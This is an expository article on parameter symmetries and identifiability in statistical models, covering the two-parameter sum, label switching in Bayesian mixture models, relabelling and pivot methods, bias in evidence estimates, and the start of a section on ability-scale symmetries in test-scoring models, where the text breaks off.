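# Parameter symmetries: why the fitted parameters of many models have no unique meaning

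## What parameter symmetries are and when parameters can be recovered

A parameter symmetry is a change to the parameters of a statistical or machine-learning model that leaves the model's predictions about observable data exactly the same. Such changes exist in neural networks and in models that cluster data, score exams or recommend films. When a model has a parameter symmetry, two analysts can fit it to the same data and get different parameter values, and more data of the same kind will not show whose values are better.

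### A thermometer with two unknowns

Take a thermometer in a cold store. The store is $a$ degrees warmer than its target temperature, and the thermometer has a constant error of $b$ degrees. Nobody knows either number. Each reading, written as a deviation from the target, is the sum of the two plus random noise:

$$y_i = a + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, 1),$$

where $N(m, v)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. This is a model, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible data, and $a$ and $b$ are its parameters, the numbers that the rule leaves open. The true deviation $a$ is also a latent variable: a quantity that nobody observes and that an analyst has to infer. Larger models often have one latent variable for every data point, such as the cluster to which the point belongs.

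The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the actual readings, viewed as a function of $a$ and $b$. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about $a$ and $b$ before any reading comes in. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data:

$$p(a, b \mid y) \;\propto\; p(a, b)\,\prod_i N(y_i;\, a + b,\, 1).$$

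The likelihood depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum. A store that is 2 degrees too warm, with an accurate thermometer, produces the same readings as a store at the correct temperature with a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high. So does a store that is 50 degrees too warm with a thermometer that reads 48 degrees low.

### Identifiability, symmetries and orbits

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of the observable data. The parameters are identifiable if different settings always give different distributions, that is, if $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$ only when $\theta = \theta'$. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two settings with the same distribution observationally equivalent, and they extend identifiability to functions of the parameters. Such a function is identifiable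 exactly when it has the same value at all equivalent settings. In the thermometer model, $a + b$ is identifiable but $a$ is not.

A parameter symmetry is an invertible map $\sigma$ on the parameters for which

$$p(y \mid \sigma(\theta)) = p(y \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every possible data set } y.$$

In *Detecting Parameter Symmetries in Probabilistic Models*, Nishihara, Minka and Tarlow (2013) deliberately leave the prior out of this condition. The likelihood terms repeat as data accumulate and the prior does not, so it is the symmetries of the likelihood terms that stop the posterior from narrowing to a single peak.

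For any number $q$, the shift $T_q(a, b) = (a + q,\, b - q)$ is a symmetry of the thermometer model. Applying $T_q$ and then $T_r$ gives $T_{q+r}$, which is also a symmetry. $T_0$ changes nothing, and $T_{-q}$ undoes $T_q$. Mathematicians call a set of transformations with these properties (closure under composition, an identity, and an inverse for each member) a group. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that the symmetries of any model form a group. If two changes each leave the output the same, so does making both, and so does undoing either one. A few simple symmetries can therefore generate many others. For example, repeatedly swapping pairs of units can produce every possible ordering of them.

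The orbit of a setting is the set of all settings that the group can turn it into. Here each orbit is a straight line on which $a + b$ is constant, so $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(50, -48)$ share an orbit. A quantity is invariant if it has the same value everywhere on each orbit. The lack of identifiability matters only if the analyst needs a quantity that is not invariant. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, apply this idea to tasks, where the symmetry does not affect a task that gives the same output everywhere on each orbit. Forecasting the next thermometer reading is such a task, but deciding whether to turn up the refrigeration requires $a$, which varies along each orbit.

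Symmetries also depend on how the analyst writes the model. The thermometer model has no redundancy if it is written with the single parameter $\mu = a + b$. Nishihara and colleagues give a less obvious example, a classifier that computes a noisy score for each class and picks the highest. If the inference program averages over the noise analytically, the only kind of symmetry they find is adding the same vector to the weights of every class. If the program keeps the noise terms as separate unknowns and treats their distribution as a prior, rescaling all weights and noise terms together is also a symmetry.

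### Five common types

| Type | Change to the parameters | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $(\mu_1, \mu_2) \to (\mu_2, \mu_1)$ | $f(\mu_1) + f(\mu_2) = f(\mu_2) + f(\mu_1)$ |
| Sign flip | $(u, v) \to (-u, -v)$ | $(-u)(-v) = uv$ |
| Scaling | $(u, v) \to (cu,\, v/c)$ with $c > 0$ | $(cu)(v/c) = uv$ |
| Translation | $(\alpha, \beta) \to (\alpha + c,\, \beta + c)$ | $(\alpha + c) - (\beta + c) = \alpha - \beta$ |
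| Rotation | $(U, V) \to (UR,\, VR)$ with $RR^\top = I$ | $(UR)(VR)^\top = U R R^\top V^\top = UV^\top$ |

In the last row of the table, the rows of the matrices $U$ and $V$ give the positions of objects along latent axes, and $R$ rotates the axes. The thermometer model's parameters enter as a sum rather than a difference, so its translation symmetry shifts them in opposite directions.

Permutations and sign flips are discrete, so they produce separate copies of a good setting, up to $k!$ of them for $k$ interchangeable units and $2^k$ for $k$ independent signs, with worse settings in between. The parameters look identifiable close to any one copy. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) describes a symmetric mixture of normal distributions in which $\mu$ and $-\mu$ give the same predictions, so $|\mu|$ is invariant but $\mu$ is not. An analyst who knows the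 sign from another source can still recover $\mu$ from $|\mu|$.

Scalings, translations and rotations are continuous symmetries. Equally good settings form a connected ridge, so each has others arbitrarily close to it, and the likelihood is flat in at least one direction. This makes the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of information, singular. The rotation case is not entirely continuous, because the condition $RR^\top = I$ also allows mirror reflections, which no gradual rotation can produce.

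A larger symmetry group leaves fewer quantities invariant. *Peace Sells, But Whose Songs Connect?* (2025), a network analysis of thrash metal songs, compares models that give each song a position in a latent space. When connections depend on the inner products of positions, the positions are identifiable up to rotation and reflection, and the inner products are invariant. When connections depend on distances, all the positions can also be translated together, which preserves the distances but changes the inner products.

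### What goes wrong when the sum is known and the parts are not

Nishihara and colleagues use the two-parameter sum to show how a symmetry damages inference. Suppose we know from a very large number of readings that $a + b = 2$, and that the parameters have independent $N(0, 100)$ priors. The sum $s = a + b$ and the difference $d = a - b$ are then independent under the prior, each with variance 200. The data determine $s$ but give no information about $d$, which keeps its prior variance. Since $a = (s + d)/2 = 1 + d/2$, and $d/2$ has variance $200/4 = 50$, the posterior for $a$ alone is $N(1, 50)$, as is the posterior for $b$ alone.

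Each of these marginal distributions is correct, and a table of results would normally report them as $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, each with a standard deviation of 7.1. A reader would not learn from this that the sum is known exactly, and might conclude that the data show that $a$ is near 1. *Unidentified*, a worked example of the same model, warns about this misreading. The standard deviation of each parameter falls from 10 in the prior to about 7.05 in the posterior, which looks like progress towards the true value. The fall occurs because half of the prior variance of $a$ came from uncertainty about the sum, which the data remove. The other half came from uncertainty about the difference between $a$ and $b$, and more readings will not reduce it.

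Inference suffers when a program stores the marginals and discards the dependence between them. Many approximate methods do this because a product of separate distributions is easy to compute with. Such a program treats $a$ and $b$ as independent with variance 50 each, which gives their sum variance 100, so it predicts $N(2, 100)$ for a quantity whose value is exactly 2. The variance of the sum was 200 before any data, so under this approximation an unlimited supply of readings only halves it.

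Other approximations err in the opposite direction. Variational inference picks the distribution from a simple family that is closest to the posterior, and its usual measure of closeness heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none. With 100 readings, the best independent normal approximation by this measure gives $a$ a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the correct 7.1. It predicts the sum reasonably well but greatly understates the uncertainty about the store's temperature.

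Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior, remains correct in principle but can become very slow. *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the documentation of the statistical software Stan, fits the two-parameter sum in three versions. Stan's sampler simulates a particle that moves over the posterior in small steps, and the more steps a draw needs, the longer it takes. A draw took about 3 steps with one parameter in place of two, about 150 with two parameters and priors of standard deviation 10, and about 1,400 with two parameters and no proper prior. In that last version the posterior is not a probability distribution, because the ridge runs to infinity at constant height, and the estimates of the individual parameters reached the thousands. The estimate of the sum was still 0.16 or 0.17 in all three versions, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

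Removing a redundancy may not always make sampling faster. Florens and Simoni argue that for some latent-variable models, MCMC explores the posterior better when the redundant parameters are kept. The Stan timings come from a toy model with one sampler, so both findings can be true.

### What data, priors and conventions can each do

More readings of the same kind cannot break a likelihood symmetry. Compare the posterior at a setting $\theta$ with the posterior at another point $\sigma(\theta)$ on its orbit:

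$$\frac{p(\sigma(\theta) \mid y)}{p(\theta \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid \sigma(\theta))\; p(\sigma(\theta))}{p(y \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)} = \frac{p(\sigma(\theta))}{p(\theta)}.$$

The likelihoods cancel for any number of observations. Under the $N(0, 100)$ priors, the posterior density at $(1, 1)$ is about 27 billion times that at $(50, -48)$, the same ratio as before the first reading. This differs from weak identification, which can result from sparse data, in which case more data can fix it. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) illustrates weak identification with a posterior ridge of standard deviation 1,000 where reasonable data would have given about 1.

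A different kind of data can make both parameters identifiable. If someone puts the thermometer in melting ice, those readings depend on $b$ alone, so the combined likelihood no longer has the symmetry.

Without such a test, the prior determines where the posterior lies on the orbit. Changing the prior for $b$ to $N(0, 1)$, while keeping the readings and everything else the same, moves the posterior for $a$ from $N(1, 50)$ to roughly $N(1.98, 0.99)$. If the thermometer came with a good calibration certificate, this is a sensible use of outside knowledge. If the analyst chose the prior to make the software converge, no evidence supports the narrow posterior for $a$. Florens and Simoni consider the extreme case of the same model with a prior that puts all its probability on the line where the two parameters are equal. Both parameters are then formally identifiable in the Bayesian sense, but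 Florens and Simoni regard identification by such a prior as artificial.

In most estimation problems, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) points out that this does not hold within a set of equivalent settings. The posterior concentrates on the set, but within it the posterior can keep the shape of the prior however much data is collected. One remedy, which *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) credits to Giacomini and Kitagawa, is to choose a prior only for what the data can determine, and then report the range of answers under every possible prior within the equivalent settings. This range may be wide, but it does not depend on an arbitrary choice among those priors.

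Gauge fixing, a term from physics, removes the redundancy by convention. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, define gauge freedoms as directions in parameter space along which the predictions do not change. They define fixing the gauge as adding constraints that make the parameter values unique. In the thermometer model, the convention $b = 0$ gives $a = 2$, and the convention $a = b$ gives $a = 1$. Neither value of $a$ is a finding about the store, but analysts who adopt the same convention can compare their numbers.

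Some fitting procedures fix a gauge without anyone choosing it. The common L2 penalty, $a^2 + b^2$, has a single minimum on the line $a + b = 2$, at $(1, 1)$. Posfai and colleagues point out that such a penalty during fitting also changes the predictions, which pure gauge fixing never does. A penalty on $|a| + |b|$ does not determine the parameters, because it equals 2 at every point between $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Stan's *Collinearity of predictors in regressions* notes that the corresponding prior is not enough to identify the two intercepts.

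### Failures that no familiar symmetry explains

A known group of symmetries does not always account for every pair of equivalent settings. Zhao and colleagues call parameters identifiable up to a group when the group can map any setting to every other setting that computes the same function. This fails in their example of a single ReLU neuron, a common building block of neural networks, which computes $\max(0,\, wx + v)$ from an input $x$. With $(w, v) = (0, 0)$ or $(0, -1)$, the neuron outputs zero for every input. The familiar symmetries of ReLU networks, positive rescaling and permutation, cannot map one setting to the other, because rescaling $(0, 0)$ gives $(0, 0)$ again and there is no second neuron to swap with.

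A map that swaps just the two settings above and leaves all others alone is invertible and preserves the function, so it meets the bare definition of a symmetry. If such made-to-order maps count, every failure of identifiability trivially comes from a symmetry, which doesn't help an analyst. The useful claim is about structured families such as permutations, rescalings and rotations, for which invariance is necessary for identifiability but not sufficient. For example, the sign of $v$ is invariant under positive rescaling, but the function cannot determine it because it differs between the two settings.

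Some parameters cannot be recovered because the observations leave out necessary information. Nishihara and colleagues cite a 1975 result by Anastasios Tsiatis on competing risks, where a patient could die of any of several causes and the records contain only the time and cause of death. Those records do not determine the joint distribution of the times at which each cause would have killed the patient. They also cannot contradict the assumption that the causes act independently, even if it is false.

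## Mixture models: swapping the cluster labels

A mixture model describes data that come from several groups when nobody recorded which group each observation belongs to. The model numbers the groups arbitrarily, so swapping the labels of groups 1 and 2 doesn't change any prediction.

### K! copies of every answer

When each of the $K$ groups, or components, is a normal distribution, the likelihood is

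$$p(y \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, N(y_i;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2).$$

Component $k$ has a mean $\mu_k$, a variance $\sigma_k^2$ and a weight $w_k$, which is its share of the population. Each observation also has a latent variable $z_i$, the number of the component that produced it, and the inner sum averages over its possible values. Relabelling the components replaces $(w_k, \mu_k, \sigma_k)$ by $(w_{\tau(k)}, \mu_{\tau(k)}, \sigma_{\tau(k)})$ for some permutation $\tau$ of the numbers 1 to $K$. The inner sum then has the same terms in a different order, so the likelihood does not change. There are $K!$ permutations, or 2 for two components, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten.

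If the prior is exchangeable, meaning that it treats all the components alike, the posterior has the same symmetry as the likelihood. Every posterior peak with $K$ distinct components then has $K! - 1$ exact copies elsewhere in the parameter space.

Suppose that 70% of a large data set lies around $-2$ and 30% around 2, with variance 1 in each group. The posterior has two equally high peaks, at $(\mu_1, \mu_2, w_1) = (-2, 2, 0.7)$ and at $(2, -2, 0.3)$. The symmetry means that

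$$p(\mu_1, \mu_2, w_1 \mid y) = p(\mu_2, \mu_1, 1 - w_1 \mid y),$$

so $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ have the same posterior mean, here 0, and $w_1$ has the same posterior mean as $1 - w_1$. The posterior mean of the weight is therefore 1/2 whatever the data are. An analyst who plugs these averages back into the model gets two identical components centred at 0, where the data are scarce. The resulting curve has density 0.40 at 0, against 0.05 for the mixture at either peak. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warned that this common way of summarising a posterior often gives "nonsensical answers".

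Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, demonstrate label switching on one of the field's oldest data sets, the ratio of forehead to body length for 1,000 crabs. W. F. R. Weldon, who supplied the measurements, suspected two new subspecies, and Karl Pearson analysed the data with a two-component mixture in 1894. Jasra and colleagues fitted two normal components with exchangeable priors, using reversible-jump MCMC, a sampler that can also move between models with different numbers of components. They kept the last 88,000 draws and then permuted the labels "for effect", so their plots show what complete switching looks like rather than what the sampler did unaided.

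The two components had the same posterior mean, and every crab had a probability close to 1/2 of belonging to component 1, so these summaries didn't show which crab belonged where. But the posterior for each mean had two separate peaks, one for each possible subspecies. After Jasra and colleagues realigned the labels with Stephens's algorithm, component 1 was the one with the lower mean, and the membership probabilities separated the crabs far more clearly.

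### Why a tidy run can mislead

Label switching occurs when an MCMC run moves from one copy of a peak to another. The Gibbs sampler, the most common sampler for mixtures, alternates between drawing a component for every observation given the current parameters and drawing new parameters given those assignments. To swap two labels, it would have to reassign almost every observation in both components at once. Celeux, Kamary and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models*, note that the probability of a switch falls to zero as the number of observations grows.

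Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 observations from four well-separated normal distributions, centred at $-3$, 0, 3 and 6, and ran a Gibbs sampler for 150,000 iterations after a warm-up. The sampler visited only one of the 24 relabelled copies, even though its output looked excellent, with four steady traces at the correct means. On the same data, a tempering sampler, which temporarily flattens the posterior to cross regions of low probability, visited 22 of the copies.

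Researchers disagree about whether the first run failed. For Jasra and colleagues, a sampler has not converged until it has explored every labelling. Celeux and colleagues report a contrary view from John Geweke, that a Gibbs sampler does well when it stays in one mode. Geweke has a point, since the other copies contain no further information about the data. But a sampler that cannot reach the copies may also miss peaks that are not copies. Celeux and colleagues illustrate this with two components whose weights are fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and whose true means are 0 and 2.5. The unequal fixed weights remove the symmetry, but a second peak remains where the means are roughly swapped. Its posterior density is lower than the main peak's by a factor of at least $e^{50}$, yet a Gibbs sampler that starts near it can stay there for any run of realistic length, and its traces may look normal.

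One way to make the sampler switch labels, which takes little computation, is to permute the labels at random at the end of each iteration, as Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter proposed in 2001. The sampler then visits the $K!$ copies evenly if the number of iterations is much larger than $K!$. With ten components there are about 3.6 million copies, so 20,000 draws are far too few. The permutation doesn't help the sampler find peaks that aren't relabeled copies of ones it has already visited. It also removes a useful diagnostic, because forced switching isn't evidence that the sampler moves freely.

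Standard convergence checks can give both false alarms and false reassurance. The statistic $\hat{R}$ compares the variation between independent runs, or chains, with the variation inside each one, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. If two chains for the example with means at $-2$ and 2 settle on opposite labellings, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 for $\mu_1$, then $\hat{R}$ for $\mu_1$ is about 28, although both chains have found the same clusters. It is close to 1 if they settle on the same labelling, even though neither has visited the other copy. Stan's *Label switching in mixture models* warns that switching also compromises the effective sample size, the usual estimate of how many independent draws a run is equivalent to. Checking the log-likelihood or the predictions avoids this particular problem, since neither depends on the labels.

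Partial switching is the worst case for anyone who averages the raw draws. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, compare three chains for the difference $\mu_2 - \mu_1$. The chain that switched evenly gave a formally correct posterior that did not show how far apart the groups were. The chain that never switched did show this, though it explored the posterior very incompletely. The chain that switched once gave a wrong answer. In the example above, a run that spends 80% of its time at one peak and 20% at the other gives an average of $-1.2$ for $\mu_1$, which describes neither group.

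### The factor K! in model evidence

Unvisited copies do matter when an analyst wants to choose the number of components. The usual Bayesian tool is the model evidence, or marginal likelihood: the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over its prior. In 1995 Chib, in *Marginal likelihood from the Gibbs output*, proposed to compute it from a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem,

$$m_K(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta^*)\; p(\theta^*)}{p(\theta^* \mid y)},$$

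which holds for any parameter setting $\theta^*$. The numerator is easy to calculate. Chib estimated the denominator, the posterior density at $\theta^*$, from the draws of a Gibbs sampler.

Radford Neal objected that the Gibbs sampler usually fails to visit all the copies. If the peaks are well separated, each holds $1/K!$ of the posterior probability. A sampler that stays at one peak assigns it all the probability, so the estimated density at $\theta^*$ is too large by a factor of $K!$ and the estimated evidence is too small by the same factor. *Evidence estimation in finite and infinite mixture models and applications*, a 2022 paper that compares estimators of this kind, confirms that the factor is exact in this extreme case. The factor is $K$ times larger for $K$ components than for $K - 1$, so model comparisons favour too few clusters.

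According to *On the use of marginal posteriors in marginal likelihood estimation via importance-sampling* (2013), Neal warned that correcting the estimate by multiplying it by $K!$ works only when the peaks are well separated, and suggested either adding relabelling moves to the sampler or using a constrained prior. In 2003, Johannes Berkhof and colleagues proposed averaging the estimated density over all $K!$ permutations of $\theta^*$, which imposes the missing symmetry. Marin and Robert (2008), in *Approximating the marginal likelihood in mixture models*, compared this average with Chib's original estimate on the speeds of 82 galaxies, a standard test set for mixtures.

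| Components | Log evidence, Chib's estimate | Log evidence, permutation average | Gap | $\log K!$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −116.37 | −115.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −105.14 | −103.35 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 4 | −104.19 | −102.66 | 1.53 | 3.18 |
| 5 | −103.91 | −101.93 | 1.98 | 4.79 |

With two or three components the gap is exactly $\log K!$. With four or five the peaks overlap and the sampler moves between several labellings, so multiplying by $K!$ overcorrects. The permutation averages favour five components over three by a factor of about 4, whereas multiplying Chib's estimates by $K!$ would give a factor of about 68.

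*Importance sampling schemes for evidence approximation in mixture models* (2013) calls it an accepted fact that Chib's estimate needs label switching to converge, as Neal had objected. The computation needed for the permutation average grows with $K!$, so for larger models Marin and Robert use a random subset of permutations, such as 100. They also point out that if the sampler is stuck at a minor peak, the average is symmetric but still wrong, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Brute force is a possible check for small models. According to *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis* (2013), Neal used $10^8$ draws to get a benchmark of −226.791 for Chib's three-component example, and even then the standard error was 0.089. *Efficiently Computed Marginal Likelihoods for Multivariate Mixture Models* (2025) combines relabelled draws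 with an estimator that is symmetric by construction, and proves that the estimate converges to the correct value if the sampler converges.

### Ordering the components

An analyst who wants to describe individual clusters needs consistent labels. The simplest convention is to sort the components in every draw, for instance so that $\mu_1 < \mu_2 < \dots < \mu_K$. This is a form of gauge fixing, because exactly one of the $K!$ relabelled versions of a draw satisfies the ordering. Jasra and colleagues explain that sorting is equivalent to using a new prior that is $K!$ times the old one where the ordering holds and zero elsewhere. A Stan case study on identifying mixture models proves that, if the original prior is exchangeable, this change does not affect the posterior average of any label-invariant quantity.

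The averages for individual components are less reliable. Suppose two clusters have the same mean and differ only in spread, and that the posterior for each mean is independently $N(0, 1)$. Sorting by the mean gives averages of $-0.56$ and $0.56$, a gap that comes entirely from the sorting. The two labels also no longer correspond to the narrow cluster and the wide one. Jasra and colleagues found a real case when they fitted six components to the galaxy data and compared sorting with Stephens's algorithm. The estimated means, in thousands of kilometres per second, were:

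| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by mean | 8.07 | 16.46 | 19.90 | 22.21 | 25.62 | 34.84 |
| Stephens's algorithm | 9.71 | 19.01 | 19.88 | 22.71 | 22.86 | 32.92 |

Stephens's algorithm found two pairs of components with nearly equal means. Sorting by the mean cannot distinguish the components within each pair. After sorting, the posteriors for components 2 and 5 still had several peaks, which suggests that each label covered more than one cluster.

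With several measurements per observation, the analyst also has to choose which one to sort by. This can be easy, as in *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025), which sorts two hidden groups by the first coordinate of their mean because that coordinate separated them in its data. With many groups, there may be no single coordinate that separates them all. Sorting also prevents the fitted model from being used to answer some questions. If the model requires $\mu_1 < \mu_2$, the estimated probability that $\mu_1 > \mu_2$ is zero for any data, as Stan's documentation points out.

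### Matching each draw to a reference

Relabelling algorithms let the sampler run without constraints and choose a permutation for each draw afterwards. Stephens's version looks for permutations that make the draws agree about which observation belongs where. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, sets out the steps:

1. For each draw $t$, compute $p_{ik}^{(t)}$, the probability that observation $i$ belongs to component $k$ under that draw's parameters.
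2. Average these probabilities over all the draws, with their current labels, to get a reference table $q_{ik}$.
3. For each draw, find the permutation that brings its table closest to the reference, by minimising $\sum_{i,k} p_{ik} \log(p_{ik}/q_{ik})$.
4. Recompute the reference, and repeat until the total stops improving.

The sum in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Step 3 is an assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve without trying all $K!$ permutations. Storage is a bigger burden, since a run with 10,000 draws, 1,000 observations and 10 components needs a table of 100 million probabilities. The procedure can also stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Jasra and colleagues recommend running it from several starting points.

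When clusters overlap heavily, they may not correspond to real groups even if their labels are consistent. Jasra and colleagues applied the algorithm to the heights of 454 plants of two types, which C. R. Rao had analysed in 1948. Before relabelling, the two means were 13.824 and 13.819 and the weight of component 1 was 0.519, close to the equal means and weights expected from the symmetry. Afterwards the means were 13.747 and 13.897 and the weight was 0.804, whereas Rao had estimated 0.566. Jasra and colleagues had added small random amounts to the rounded heights, so the two analyses may not be strictly comparable. They argue that the algorithm worked, since it isolated one of the two copies, and that the result arose because one component can explain the data almost alone.

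Relabelling can also disturb other conventions in a model, such as the choice of baseline group. In *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection with Applications to Sleep Patterns* (2025), each group's regression coefficients are relative to a baseline group whose coefficients are zero. When the labels switch, so does the baseline. After running Stephens's algorithm, the paper therefore subtracts the baseline group's coefficients from every group's coefficients in each draw.

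Pivot methods replace the evolving reference with a fixed one. The pivotal reordering algorithm takes the parameters of the draw with the highest posterior density and permutes every other draw to lie as close to them as possible. The package that Papastamoulis describes does this by trying all $K!$ permutations for each draw. Equivalence-class methods use a reference clustering instead of reference parameters. Two lists of assignments are equivalent if they differ only in their labels, so (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) are the same clustering. For each draw, the algorithm picks the permutation that gives the most observations the same label as in the reference. This is again an assignment problem, and the method avoids storing the large table of probabilities. *Salient Bayesian Clustering for Proportional Data via a Multivariate Beta Mixture Model* (2026) uses this method.

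The result depends on the reference, or pivot. When the posterior has several peaks that are not copies of one another, a draw from one peak may have no natural match in a pivot from another, and a single pivot does not represent the smaller peaks. Papastamoulis describes an iterative version that starts from a random pivot and updates it, but this does not guarantee a good pivot. Egidi and colleagues instead use individual observations as pivots, looking for one from each cluster such that no two ever share a cluster in the posterior draws. If two pivots do share a cluster in some draw, their method discards that draw, so the remaining draws represent only the part of the posterior in which the pivots are in different clusters.

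Surplus components make matching even harder. van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, note that such components can be empty, merge with others or overlap them. An empty component contains no observations to match. *CliPS* (2026) instead treats the $K$ sets of component parameters in each draw as unlabelled points and identifies the clusters from the pattern these points form across draws.

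### Sampling only one copy

All these methods work on the output of a sampler that may have explored the posterior poorly. Hu (2026), in *Folded Transport MCMC*, proposes removing the copies before sampling. The sampler stays within a fundamental domain, a region that contains one representative of each set of equivalent settings. For mixtures, this is the region where the components are ordered by their first parameter. Inside it, the target density is $K!$ times the original posterior, so the total probability is still one.

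The method trains a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that turns simple random numbers into approximate draws from a complicated distribution. The flow proposes new settings, the program sorts their components to bring them into the region, and a standard acceptance rule corrects for errors in the flow's approximation. Hu's main aim is a convergence check that label switching does not ruin. If $\pi$ is the target density and $q$ is the proposal density, let $h = \log \pi - \log q$, and let $\operatorname{osc}(h)$ be the difference between its largest and smallest values. The spectral gap $\gamma$, which measures how fast the chain converges on a scale from 0 to 1, then satisfies

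$$\gamma \ge \frac{2}{1 + e^{\operatorname{osc}(h)}}.$$

A perfect flow has $\operatorname{osc}(h) = 0$, so the bound is 1. A flow that has learned only one of the $K!$ peaks gives the others almost no probability, which makes $h$ very large there. An oscillation of 10 pushes the bound below 0.0001, even if the chain describes the clusters well. Keeping only one of the $K!$ peaks in the target removes that source of oscillation. Hu's experiments included a three-component mixture, targets with up to 24 equivalent peaks, and vibration data from a very tall building during a typhoon. The diagnostic improved by factors of 2 to 145 in these experiments.

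Those factors are not gains in accuracy, because ordinary relabelling also recovered the correct estimates on the mixture benchmark, though it offered no evidence that the chain had converged. The new diagnostic covers the high-probability core of the posterior but not the tails. The sorted region may also still contain other peaks that are not relabelled copies. The flow learns from initial draws that the user must supply, so it may miss a peak that those draws miss. The sorted region also imposes the same ordering constraint that distorted the galaxy estimates. The method samples better under that constraint, but the constraint can still distort averages for individual components.

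### Reporting only what does not depend on labels

Some statisticians would not relabel at all. Stan's documentation takes the strict position that the only sound Bayesian inferences from such a model are those that label switching cannot change. Predictions for new observations qualify, and so does the probability that two observations belong to the same cluster,

$$c_{ij} = P(z_i = z_j \mid y),$$

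which an analyst can estimate as the share of draws in which $z_i$ and $z_j$ are equal. To get a single clustering $a$ from these probabilities, one can minimise the expected number of pairs that it wrongly joins or wrongly separates:

$$\sum_{i<j} \bigl|\, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a_j) - c_{ij} \,\bigr|.$$

With three observations and $c_{12} = 0.9$, $c_{13} = 0.2$ and $c_{23} = 0.3$, joining the first two and keeping the third separate gives a loss of $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6$, compared with 1.6 for joining all three and 1.4 for separating them all. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) recommends a similar approach, in which the sampler switches labels freely and the analyst builds a consensus clustering afterwards. It argues against preventing switches because doing so gives biased estimates when the posterior is broad.

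The approach can take a lot of computation. A data set of 1,000 observations has 499,500 pairs and far too many possible clusterings to check one by one, and each new question needs its own loss function and its own search. Jasra and colleagues often use an invariant loss when they want a single result, such as a clustering, and relabel when they want many component-specific quantities. In the clinical-trial model above, for example, labels are needed to estimate the treatment effect within each hidden group, though not the average effect over both groups.

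The two positions are closer than they look, because a description can identify a cluster without a label. Relabelling does not change "the smallest of the six means" or "the mean of the cluster that contains galaxy 17". The sorted estimate of 8.07 is a correct estimate of the smallest mean. It misleads only if a reader takes it for the mean of one particular cluster that persists from draw to draw. Sorting and pivotal observations are both ways of choosing a description. If the analyst states the description, readers can judge whether it picks out the same cluster throughout the posterior.

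### When the symmetry is harmless, and topic models

Label switching hardly matters to an analyst who wants one good point estimate. Egidi and colleagues observe that maximum likelihood has $K!$ equally good solutions that all lead to the same conclusions, so any of them will do. But a point estimate leaves out the uncertainty, including any competing peaks. Label switching is also easy to handle when the clusters are well separated, since almost any sensible ordering or pivot recovers the same labels. And if the analyst has real prior knowledge, for example that one component describes healthy patients and another patients with a known disease, a prior that treats the components differently can make the labels meaningful from the start.

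Jasra and colleagues point out that switching affects any model in which a hidden label selects the distribution of each observation, including hidden Markov models, where the labels form a sequence in time. Topic models, which describe documents as blends of recurring themes, have this structure as well. The probability of word $v$ in document $d$ is

$$p(v \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk}\, \phi_{kv},$$

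where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\phi_{kv}$ is the probability of the word within the topic. Renumbering the topics in both tables changes only the order of the sum. A model with 50 topics therefore has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ equivalent labellings. Topic 7 in one run need not resemble topic 7 in another, and averaging $\phi_{7v}$ over runs without matching the topics can blend unrelated themes. The predicted word probabilities do not depend on the numbering, and neither does the probability that two words in the collection came from the same topic.

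## Test-scoring models: shifting and stretching the ability scale

Exam-scoring models use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. The answers don't determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how large one unit is. Unlike clusters, students and questions are already identified, so there are no labels to swap.

### The difficulty-versus-ability model

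Nishihara and colleagues study a model of multiple-choice tests that Bachrach and others introduced in 2012. Student $p$ has an ability $a_p$. Question $q$ has a difficulty $d_q$ and a discrimination $\tau_q$, which measures how sharply the question separates students above its difficulty from students below it. An answer arises in three steps:

1. The student's advantage over the question is $t_{pq} = a_p - d_q$.
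2. Luck and attention on the day turn this into a noisy advantage, $t'_{pq} \sim N(t_{pq},\, 1/\tau_q)$.
3. If $t'_{pq} \ge 0$, the student answers correctly. Otherwise the student picks an option at random.

With $m$ options, the probability of a correct answer is

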